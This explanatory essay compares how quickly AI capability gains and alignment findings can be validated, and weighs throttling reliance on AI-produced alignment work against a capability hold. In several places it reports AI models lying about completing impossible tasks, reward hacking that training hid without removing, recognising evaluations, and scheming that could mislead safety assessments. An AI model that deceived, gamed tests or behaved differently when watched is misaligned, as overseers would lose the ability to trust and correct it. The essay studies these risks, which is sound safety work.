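# Fast checks on AI capability gains, slow checks on alignment findings, and whether to slow only one side

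## How a capability gain and an alignment finding are checked

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Capability research, a much larger effort, aims to make the same systems do more, or do it at lower cost. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. Until recently, people did nearly all the work in both fields. The companies that build the most capable language models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now give a growing share of this work to the models, which act as agents that write code, launch experiments, read the output and decide what to try next.

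A *capability gain* is an improvement in what an AI system can do, or in the cost of doing it. An *alignment finding* is a claim that a model behaves as its developers intend, or that a method of training or testing makes models do so. *Validation* means gathering enough evidence that a result is true to act on it, and the *validation lag* is the time this takes. If agents produce alignment findings faster than anyone can validate them, a developer may want to slow its use of those agents, and must then decide whether to slow capability research as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. Whether the lag differs between the two fields, and by how much, depends on how results in each are checked.

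### Two results, step by step

Suppose a research agent reports two results on the same morning. One is a change to a training recipe, such as a different mix of practice problems, that makes a model better at writing code. The other is a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users. The durations given for these hypothetical examples are order-of-magnitude estimates for a well-equipped laboratory.

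To check the coding change, researchers first train one small model with the new recipe and another with the old one, then compare them. Within hours or about a day, they learn whether the change breaks anything and whether it seems to improve performance. A single pair of runs proves little, because results vary slightly with the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the data and the model's starting values. So researchers repeat both recipes with several seeds in parallel, which takes more computing but hardly more time. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, and the new recipe scores 3 points higher. With one run of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.4 points, so the gain is suggestive at best. With five runs of each, it is √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 points, and the same gain is nearly five standard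 errors from zero, too large to plausibly be luck.

The score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic marking scheme. Here the tasks are programming problems whose solutions must pass a set of tests, and running them takes minutes to hours. The score shows how many of those problems the model solves, but not how closely they resemble real programmers' work, and some benchmarks have faults. The last check is a larger training run, since some changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one. This takes days to weeks and a great deal of computing, and it shows whether the large model writes better code. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes capability research as a loop in which researchers train a model, measure it against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.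 The loop is quick because the properties researchers want are generally easy to measure.

The check on the anti-deception method starts the same way and just as fast. A benchmark for it might consist of programming tasks that have no solution, scored by the share of attempts in which the model claims success anyway. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples. Suppose the new method reduces such a rate to 2 per cent across several seeds. After a day, the capability result and the alignment result look equally good, since each is an improved benchmark score.

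The score is harder to interpret for deception. A model could score 2 per cent because it has stopped deceiving, because it has learnt to recognise unsolvable programming tasks, or because it deceives in ways the scoring program misses. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model against bad intentions that appeared in its chain of thought, the running notes in which a model reasons before it answers. The training hid the model's reward hacking (cheating to obtain a high score) without removing it. A deception benchmark is therefore an *alignment proxy*, something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly.

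A held-out test, which the researcher, human or AI, could not see or optimise against, narrows the possibilities. If all the training concerned code, the test might be a set of business negotiations in which the model has a reason to lie. Running it takes hours, though writing a good one may take weeks. A low rate of lying is evidence that honesty carried over from code to business negotiations, but the model may still have noticed in both settings that it was being tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent writing an evaluation might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public account of the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

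An open-ended audit has no fixed list of questions. Auditors spend days or weeks with the model, try to provoke bad behaviour, follow up whatever looks odd and, where they have the tools, examine the model's internal workings. Transformer reports that Anthropic has built agents that do some of this work, though with many limitations. An audit can find a kind of deception that nobody had thought to test for. If it finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how good the auditors are. Checking their skill takes a separate experiment, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors detect it. Marks and colleagues (2025), whose work Carlsmith lists as an example, tested auditing techniques this way.

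Alignment findings are harder to check on a larger model than coding gains are. A larger model that solves more programming problems has more coding ability, but one with the same low deception score as the small model may be just as honest or may be better at spotting tests, so the score is weaker evidence of honesty. Anthropic also says that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. Checking the alignment finding takes weeks if the larger model exists and months if the developer has yet to train it.

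Models then go through further training, often to make them better at particular jobs, and this can undo earlier alignment work. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models became notably misaligned. A developer therefore has to repeat the deception tests after each later stage of training, which takes days or weeks each time, and the results cover only the stages it has tested.

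Months of monitoring a deployed model show how it behaves on tasks that nobody designed as tests. Deceptions that are rare or need an unusual context may still not appear, so there is no natural point at which to stop collecting evidence. Developers also cannot test the behaviour that matters most because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they cannot safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. By contrast, if researchers are wrong about the coding change, a training run fails and they try again.

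No single step settles whether a model is safe, so developers combine the evidence in an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe. Anthropic's report, for example, bases its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the training the models received, and an alignment assessment of the models. Each line alone supports no more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How much stronger they are together depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Two tests that each miss a deceptive model one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if both fail because the model recognises tests. Bowkis and colleagues count weighing such overlaps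 among the hardest alignment research tasks to check.

### A number, an experiment, an argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, and his division explains much of the contrast between the two histories. In what he calls "number go up" domains, evaluators check whether a precise metric improved. The standard example is how well a language model predicts internet text. In normal science, such as biology or physics, evaluators ask whether an experiment was well run, whether the interpretation fits other data, and what that interpretation predicts. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this second group. These questions are less precise, but people have a strong record of answering them, which he credits to constant contact with experiment and to formal methods of proof.

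People can't use observation or mathematics to test conceptual research, so they evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it, and no answer arrives in time to show who was right. Carlsmith's central examples are philosophy and futurism, where he considers the human record fairly weak. He classifies research by the evidence available for judging it, not by the depth of the idea. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wasn't conceptual research for his purposes because observation and mathematics could test it.

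Capability and alignment research both involve improving metrics, normal science and conceptual work, in different proportions. Capability research has many metrics, but its researchers also interpret puzzling results and choose between experiments, as other scientists do, and a company's overall plan for reaching more general AI is partly conceptual. Alignment research also has metrics, such as rates of deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and AI agents have already run experiments aimed at improving such metrics. Much of the remaining alignment work is normal science, which Carlsmith considers unusually well equipped because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run tests at computer speed, often with much less computing than a capability experiment needs. He worries most about the conceptual work, which includes identifying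 threats, developing approaches that nobody can yet test, and combining mixed evidence into a case for safety.

In the example, testing whether better-disguised scenarios change the deception score is normal science. Deciding that results on today's model justify trust in a much stronger successor is largely a conceptual judgement, and the coding change can go from trial run to adoption without any such judgement.

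Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks within a project, following Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as in proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree, as they do over what a paper's results imply. Fuzziness alone need not slow anyone down. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, because a reviewer's approval is then no longer good evidence that the work is correct.

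They claim only that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research, because its results concern proxies and somebody has to judge what each proxy implies. Work that looks crisp can also involve hidden fuzzy choices. An agent that does automated red teaming (attacking a model to provoke bad behaviour) has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scene and how to interpret what happened. The coding change also involves a fuzzy choice, since somebody has to pick a benchmark that reflects useful programming, but programmers tend to notice a poor choice when they start to use the model.

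### Prediction, replication and downstream use

When researchers can't measure a finding directly, one way to get evidence for it is to predict results that nobody has yet observed. If the anti-deception method removed an inclination to deceive, disguising the tests better should not change the deception rate, and giving the model a stronger incentive to lie should raise it only a little. If researchers have identified internal activity that accompanies deception, that activity should fade along with the behaviour. Because each prediction could fail, its success would be evidence for the finding. Carlsmith cites work on a model's internal circuits in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) intervened on the relevant features to confirm the causes they had proposed. Such tests can take hours or days, but thinking of a prediction on which rival explanations disagree often takes longer.

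Replication means another team getting the same result, preferably with its own code and on a different model. It guards against bugs, luck and fraud, and for a small experiment it may take only days. It doesn't protect against a flaw that both teams share, such as the same faulty deception benchmark, and AI agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more blind spots than two groups of people would. Someone also has to do the replication and act on the result. Transformer describes a high-profile 2006 paper that helped cement the theory that a subtype of amyloid beta protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the hypothesis it supported gathered thousands of citations and guided the field for nearly 20 years.

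Downstream use exposes errors because later work that builds on a false result tends to go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues credit this kind of iteration with much of science's progress, though it can be slow. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Downstream use works well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in psychology, where they are not. It checks the coding change quickly, because developers can see whether the next model built on the new recipe improves. For the anti-deception method, it means training a real model with the method and putting that model to work, and the failure people fear is one that stays hidden. A developer therefore gets evidence from downstream use only after it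 has begun to act on the finding.

### Producing findings and relying on them

An AI agent produces an alignment finding when it runs the experiments and writes up the result. A developer relies on the finding when it changes a model's training, safeguards or release decision because of it. An unread finding neither endangers nor helps anyone. Producing findings and relying on them can happen at different speeds. Carlsmith describes a fully automated research process that continues while people evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only where they find a problem. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the quality or safety of the research.

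*Throttling reliance* means limiting how fast AI-produced alignment findings may influence training, safeguards or release decisions. A company might keep the anti-deception method out of any model it plans to release until a human team has replicated the result and run its own held-out test. It might keep an older monitoring system running beside one that agents had designed, instead of switching over. It might give AI-produced evidence only limited weight in a safety assessment, or cap the number of such findings it adopts each month so that reviewers can keep up. Agents would meanwhile keep running alignment experiments at full speed, and the queue of unused findings would grow.

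Deciding where the limit should apply is harder than the definition suggests. Current models write experimental code, run it and plot the results, and laboratories use them to interpret other models and monitor their reasoning, so a finding published under human names may rest on a good deal of AI labour. Anthropic's risk report has a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment. This counts as reliance only if an objection from Claude, or the lack of one, would change the company's decision. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and assemble the safety assessment from evidence that agents helped to gather. A limit is fairly easy to apply at that stage because people already handle the evidence before a decision is made. In a later stage, agents increasingly assemble the assessment themselves, and human researchers resemble a funding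 body that reads its grantees' reports.

Some alignment findings are evidence of danger, and Carlsmith counts these among the benefits of automated alignment research. Acting quickly on a false reassurance may put an unsafe model into use, while acting quickly on a false alarm wastes time, so a sensible throttle would delay reassuring findings but not warnings.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

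Most of the available figures are Anthropic's own. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) adds that over 90 per cent of the work was at or above the level "AI collaborates", and that Claude worked fully autonomously in no part that the company measured. Anthropic also says that its agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but gives no comparable figure for OpenAI's present work. In the one outside check, METR, a non-profit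 that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly thanks to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and relays METR's caution that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real gain. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,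 reports that Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

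## The argument that slowing only the use of alignment work widens the safety gap

A developer whose agents are speeding up its capability research may doubt the alignment findings that they also produce, and throttle reliance on those findings while the capability work carries on at full speed. Some would conclude that this widens the *safety gap*, the distance between the capability level a developer has reached and the level for which it has checked evidence of safety. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

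1. AI agents speed up capability research, and each stronger model supplies better agents, so capabilities rise faster over time.
2. Developers can confirm most capability gains quickly, and can build the next model on them soon afterwards.
3. Alignment findings take longer to validate, and agents can produce them faster than people can check them.
4. A developer has checked evidence of safety at a given capability level only once it has validated findings that apply at that level.
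5. Sound alignment findings, once in use, improve the models and tools with which a developer does its later alignment work.
6. Throttling reliance delays that use and does nothing by itself to slow capability research.

The conclusion is that if a developer slows its use of alignment work while automated capability research continues, capabilities will get further ahead of the alignment evidence that has been checked. A developer with good reason to slow that use therefore also has good reason for a *capability hold*, a deliberate stop or limit on further capability gains while it checks the alignment work.

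Saying that the gap "widens" could mean that it is wider than it was last year, wider than it would be under a hold, or wider than it would be with no throttle. The premises support the comparison with a hold much better than the comparison with no throttle. Whether the gap is wider than it was last year depends on conditions that a simple model can make explicit.

### Two feedback loops

The argument depends on two feedback loops that Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety*. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, access to increasingly capable AI drives further progress in capabilities. In the AI safety feedback loop, *safe* access to increasingly capable AI improves people's ability to handle still more capable AI safely. The word "safe" matters because an agent's report on another model's honesty is useful only to someone with grounds to believe it, whereas an improved training recipe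 is useful if it works, whatever the motives of the agent that improved it.

Carlsmith places these loops in a deliberately simple model. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the ground and releases poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that shows some of it (risk evaluation), and they can always stand still (capability restraint). *AI for AI safety* treats these three "security factors" as central.

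A developer can stay safe by extending its safety range faster than the capability frontier advances, or by holding the frontier back. Problems arise if AI does the capability research while alignment research still has to wait for people, who are slower and scarcer. Unless the alignment problem turns out to need little work, Carlsmith expects those people to run out of time without significant restraint on capabilities. A policy of limiting the use of AI alignment work brings back some of that human bottleneck, but only for alignment. Carlsmith calls a similar choice, declining to use AI labour for safety, "reverse d/acc", after Vitalik Buterin's term "d/acc" for developing defensive technologies ahead of harmful ones.

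His argument, though, is against a developer giving up on AI labour for alignment. A developer that only slows its use of alignment work should lose less, because it can still use its agents' findings once the checks are done. How much less depends on how long the findings stay useful.

A developer's safety range, meaning the models it could build safely, can also differ from what the checked evidence supports. The range depends on the developer's methods, and a method may work before anyone has shown that it does. A developer can be inside its safety range without being able to demonstrate it, or outside the range but confident that it is inside. Because the safety gap measures evidence, it reflects how much developers can verify more than how much danger remains.

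One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, objected that the frontier and the range are not independent and that most interventions move both. Carlsmith agreed that they aren't independent but defended the picture as a natural simplification. The objection bears on the sixth premise. For example, a training method that stops agents from cheating on their assignments is an alignment finding, but it also makes those agents better at capability research, so a company that delays adopting it slows its capability work a little too.

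### Why alignment might get slower feedback

Part of the case that alignment findings take longer to validate is statistical. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes showing what a system can do from showing what nobody can make it do, and average performance from the worst case. If a new model solves 60 per cent of some class of programming problems and the old one solved 50, testing each on about 450 problems is enough to put the difference three standard errors from zero. To show that a dangerous behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent runs without an instance of it, because the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate after n such runs is roughly 3/n. Those runs must also resemble the situations in which the behaviour would occur, which is harder to achieve because users may attack the model in ways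 the testers never tried. Common failures are far easier to measure, and a few hundred runs are enough to detect a fall in the rate of lying from 29 per cent to 2 per cent.

Machine time grows in proportion to the length of each task. If each of those 30,000 runs takes three seconds, one machine can finish them in about 25 hours. If each takes three days, they need 90,000 machine-days, or three months on a thousand machines.

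Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme, raised this concern in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten known failures, such as sycophancy and deception, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and then scored it on fixed benchmarks, so the agents could try many ideas. The researchers point out that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many such runs. If each test took two days, an agent would complete only one in the same 48 hours. They say alignment progress would continue, but "it may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain".

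They offer this as a possible failure mode for future work, and their experiment did not compare the two speeds. Capability work also needs long runs. To test whether its model can complete a week's engineering, a company has to let it work for a week, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the time needed to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked among the bottlenecks on AI research. However, an engineering failure leaves a broken product to inspect, while a rare deception may leave nothing that a reviewer would notice.

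*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Accelerated capabilities could then outstrip the safeguards they need. The paper also notes that little data exists on whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams. A forecast posted online, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, expects most areas of capability research to become ten times faster before safety research does. The forecast took about a week to produce, describes its model as highly uncertain, and relies mainly on the same point that capability work gets clearer feedback, so it adds little independent support. Unequal speeds are a plausible inference from how the two kinds of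 work are checked, but nobody has yet measured the size of the difference across a whole company.

### When a lag becomes a widening gap

Unequal checking times do not by themselves make a gap grow. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer finishes a new generation of its model every T days, and validating the alignment findings about any generation takes V days from the day that generation is finished. By day t the developer has finished t/T generations. It has validated the findings about those that were finished at least V days earlier, which is (t − V)/T generations. Subtracting one from the other gives

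lag = t/T − (t − V)/T = V/T.

If validation takes 180 days and a generation takes 120, the checked evidence is 180/120 = 1.5 generations behind. If a generation takes 30 days, it is 180/30 = 6 generations behind. Neither result depends on the date, so a long but fixed delay leaves a constant gap. A gap of six generations may still be far too large if the newest model is dangerous, but it widens only if generations get shorter or validation takes longer. Validation can take longer because findings arrive faster than reviewers can check them and have to wait in a queue.

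AI could shorten both V and T. If it makes new generations arrive a times as fast and validation b times as fast, the lag becomes (a/b) × V/T. If the lag starts at 1.5 generations, speeding up capability research fourfold with no change in validation raises it to 6, while speeding up both fourfold leaves it at 1.5. The argument therefore holds only if AI speeds up capability research more than it speeds up validation.

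There are reasons to think a could become large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, the forecasters put the probability at 18 per cent. Progress at three times the old rate would cut a 120-day generation to 40 days. If validation still took 180 days, the lag would rise from 1.5 generations to 4.5.

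Validation might speed up as well. Carlsmith expects companies to put much effort into evaluating hard-to-score work, because they also want AI to do biology, design products and devise business strategies, and the methods they develop for this could carry over to alignment. He worries that these methods might arrive too late if companies automate capability research first. Chan and colleagues describe ways automation can help or hinder the people doing the checking. It can free researchers from routine coding, produce detailed logs for them to inspect and give them better monitoring tools. But it can also leave companies with fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of the code that lets them recognise a mistake.

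Counting in generations can also mislead, because more frequent releases widen the safety gap only when they reflect faster improvement. Suppose a company used to release one large improvement every 120 days and now releases a quarter of that improvement every 30 days. The lag in the model rises from 1.5 generations to 6, but the amount of unchecked capability stays the same. The capability gap is the rate of improvement multiplied by V. If a company gains one point a month on some index and takes six months to validate its findings, its checked evidence is six points behind, however it divides the gain into releases.

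### Findings that pile up

A backlog widens the gap even if capabilities advance at a steady pace. Suppose agents produce 100 alignment findings a month and reviewers check 20. The backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after six months. If reviewers take findings in order of arrival, a finding that arrives at that point waits 480/20 = 24 months before its check begins. After a year the backlog is 960 and the wait is 48 months. Each month adds four months to the wait, and therefore to V, even though individual checks take no longer than before.

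Agents can already produce findings on this scale. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods across their runs, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. At half an hour of training each, one GPU could retrain them all in about 33 days, and 33 GPUs could do it in about a day, but a person would still have to understand what each method did and decide whether a better score meant a better-behaved model. To make that easier, the researchers had each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing the result, and used a second AI monitor to compare the paper with the code.

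The size of a queue, however, is a poor measure of how much useful evidence is stuck in it. Reviewers don't have to check findings in the order they arrive, and many findings nearly duplicate one another. Of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so reviewers could learn a good deal about the rest by checking one carefully. The study reported one leading method for each of the ten failures, and a human team could manage to check ten methods.

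Reviewers who select sensibly face a much less alarming backlog than the full count of 480, but they have to select using the same measurements they are supposed to check. The agents ranked methods by benchmark score, and a deception benchmark is only a proxy for alignment. Chen and colleagues also caution that the top score among roughly 150 noisy ones is biased upwards, because a method can come first partly by luck. Reviewers who check only the top scorers will therefore see a disproportionate number of lucky results, and may never check a mediocre scorer that would have worked better in practice.

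Slowing the agents would not help much either. If the company in the example capped production at 20 findings a month, the queue would disappear, but reviewers would still check 20 a month and would have fewer to choose from. Increasing the supply of checked evidence requires more checking or better checks.

### Findings that expire

A fixed delay can do more damage than the constant lag suggests if findings stop holding for newer models. Suppose a finding about generation 10 also holds for generations 11 and 12, but changes in training or ability make it unreliable after that. If a new generation arrives every 30 days and the check takes 180 days, reviewers approve the finding just as the company finishes generation 16. By then, the finding is reliable only for models the company is no longer building.

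If a finding holds for L generations of T days each and takes V days to check, the developer can use the checked version for L × T − V days. With L = 2 and V = 180, a 120-day generation leaves 240 − 180 = 60 days of use. A 30-day generation gives 60 − 180 = −120, meaning that the finding expired 120 days before the check was complete. With 90-day generations, the finding expires just as the check ends. The throttle shortens the time each finding can be used when generations are longer than that, but when they are shorter, a developer that insists on full validation can never use a finding of this kind, however many its agents produce. The company would then have no current evidence even if development moved at a constant pace, so expiry strengthens the argument in a way that the lag calculation does not.

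It is unclear how much alignment evidence goes out of date this quickly. Measurements probably do so fastest, since a test that is hard for one model may be too easy for its successor, and Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks need adjusting to particular models for this reason. Their training methods held up somewhat better, and the improvement persisted when the selected methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But those were still modest open models from the same period, so the result may not hold for a later generation with new training and new abilities. Broader findings, such as which auditing techniques uncover hidden objectives, might remain valid for many generations. A developer that slows its reliance on alignment findings has a strong reason to check the durable ones first and to remeasure model-specific scores for each new model.

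### Three policies compared

Suppose a company has just finished generation 10 and has been producing a generation every 120 days. Validation takes 180 days, so its checked evidence reaches generation 8.5, halfway between the findings on generations 8 and 9. Automation then cuts the time between generations to 30 days, with each generation still as large a step as before. The table shows where the company stands 180 days later, assuming that reviewers keep up and that findings pass the checks and don't expire.

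| Policy | Newest model | Checked evidence reaches | Safety gap | Gap the company believes it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | Generation 16 | Generation 10 | 6 generations | Near zero, if it counts unchecked findings |
| Throttled reliance only | Generation 16 | Generation 10 | 6 generations | 6 generations |
| Throttled reliance with a capability hold | Generation 10 | Generation 10 | None | None |

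The hold closes the gap because the model that reviewers are checking findings about remains the newest one, so the findings don't expire. If the company then resumes building a generation every 30 days and validation still takes 180, the gap returns to six generations within another 180 days. To keep the gap closed, the company would have to use the hold to shorten validation, repeat the hold, or move more slowly afterwards. As Carlsmith notes, a hold also deprives safety research of help from the stronger models that the company isn't building. Proposals for imposing a hold differ in how they deal with competitors who carry on. A hold also cannot close the gap if no amount of waiting would produce a decisive check. Still, on the argument's own measure, a throttle with a hold does better than a throttle alone, and the premises support that comparison well.

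They do not show that a throttle alone is worse than no throttle. In the table, the company ends up six generations ahead of its checked evidence with or without a throttle, because adopting a finding early does not validate it. The company with no throttle has also adopted unchecked findings about generations 11 to 16, and if it counts those as evidence, its gap seems to disappear, which could be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could persuade researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, partly because its errors are likely to be harder to spot than those in human research. A company that believes its gap is close to zero has less reason to slow down, and may deploy a model or start the next one sooner than if it had kept the unchecked findings out of its safety assessment.

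Someone defending the stronger claim would answer that a sound method protects people whether or not a reviewer has approved it. If a training method that really reduces deception goes into the next model immediately, the next set of research agents will be more honest, their findings will deserve more trust, and validation will get quicker. These small gains compound. If sound findings cut validation time by 10 per cent with each generation, 180 days would become about 96 after six generations, while a company that waited for full validation would only be starting to benefit. A throttle does weaken this safety feedback loop.

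The loop can also compound errors. An unsound method might teach models to hide deception from the standard tests, and the next agents, trained the same way, would then help design the tests after that. Each generation could make validation less reliable while the company grew more confident. Whether a throttle does more harm than good therefore depends on how often unchecked findings are right, how much the sound ones help and how much damage the wrong ones do. The six premises don't specify any of these. Someone who thinks nearly all such findings are sound and errors are easy to reverse can reasonably prefer no throttle, but a person who accepts every premise can still prefer the throttle, with or without a hold, if they expect a few undetected errors to be catastrophic.

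Whether a throttle slows capabilities also depends on the company's rules. If a company refuses to release any model without checked evidence of safety, keeping unchecked findings out of the assessment delays the release, so the throttle acts as a partial hold. But if the company lets unreleased models do its capability research, its capabilities keep advancing during the delay. For a throttle to restrain capabilities much, the company would have to require checked evidence before a new model starts work as a research agent, not just before release.

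## The view that waiting cannot supply the decisive check

The lag calculation assumed that validation takes a fixed time, V, after which a developer knows whether a finding is true. Some researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) doubt that any length of time would be enough to validate the alignment findings that matter most. They think validation lacks a test that is both informative and safe to run. Without one, a developer that waits longer collects more indirect evidence but still has to guess what it implies.

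### Direct tests and safe tests

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the institute's alignment team, Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct way to learn whether a drug is harmful is to give it to patients, but they have already taken it by the time anyone finds out. A petri-dish experiment endangers nobody but shows only what the drug does in a dish. Drug developers move from petri dishes to patients through animal studies and small trials, accepting a little more risk at each stage.

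Capability research has similar stages. In Griffin's example, a developer that wants an AI to be economically productive could train it to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then of a real one, then of a whole company by any legal means. Each test is more direct than the one before, and the financial and legal risks grow gradually. Even at the last stage, an irresponsible company could fail several times and learn from it. Tests can also answer vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good, because a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay extends the point to the whole economy, where revenue, and later chip and electricity production, would show whether capability work had succeeded. Automated capability research may still be unsafe because the system it produces may be misaligned, but on this view the danger does not come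 from the feedback.

The direct way to test a dangerous model's alignment is to give it the chance to do harm. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), observe the catastrophe and then correct the weights. Developers therefore have to use indirect tests, some of which are unreliable. For example, if they reward agents for alignment research that looks good to human evaluators, the agents will produce research that looks good but may not be sound.

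The trade-off gets worse as models become more capable. A company can directly test a coding agent that sometimes lies about finishing its work by releasing it, counting the lies and retraining it, because the failures are survivable. The argument is about models that could do irreversible harm, so it is a weak objection to today's measurements of sycophancy but a much stronger one to using them as evidence that a far more capable successor can be trusted.

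*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a companion post, argues that more realistic tests do not remove the difficulty. Testers must limit the harm an untrusted model can do, whereas a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. That difference remains however realistic the test is, and a capable model might notice it. The model would need to recognise only some of the real situations in which misbehaviour would benefit it. Measuring how well a model tells tests from real use requires data from real use, which developers can't get before deployment. One commenter proposed staging a fake test and a fake deployment to see whether the model could tell them apart. Both would still be tests, so the model's failure to distinguish them would be reassuring only if real deployments were at least as hard to recognise as the fake one. A follow-up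 listed under *UK AISI Control* uses human red-teamers to put an upper limit on how well roughly human-level systems can recognise tests. Its author hopes for a better argument against scheming than any now available, though one "short of 'assurance'".

An obvious reply is to test weaker models, whose mistakes are survivable, and learn how their behaviour carries over to stronger ones. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine relies on this. Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, Agent N+1 is put to work and helps to assess Agent N+2. Each agent has to assess only one slightly more capable than itself.

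Whether that works depends on how much we can learn about superhuman models from empirical work on present ones, and on how continuous the path between them will be. Griffin names both as points of disagreement. A commenter on the note replied that progress so far has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. Smaller steps make each inference from one model to the next easier, but they require more inferences. If a developer wrongly clears a scheming model 2 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent. With 40 steps half the size and a 1 per cent risk at each, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, again about 33 per cent. Shorter steps reduce the overall risk only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises.

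Bowkis and colleagues also doubt the reply because people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than themselves. Such models often state their intentions or deceive clumsily, which makes their misalignment easy to catch. A method that works on them may work only for that reason.

### Errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues set aside two familiar worries, that the agents will sabotage the research and that they will find no solution, which everyone would at least know. Their paper is about the misleading safety assessment that honest agents and careful people could still produce.

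A useful safety assessment has to be calibrated as well as favourable. If a developer estimates a 1 per cent risk of scheming for each of many models, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming. To calibrate the estimate, researchers have to judge what each alignment proxy implies and allow for overlaps between results, and human judgement is unreliable on both. They may discover a mistake only once a dangerous model is in use.

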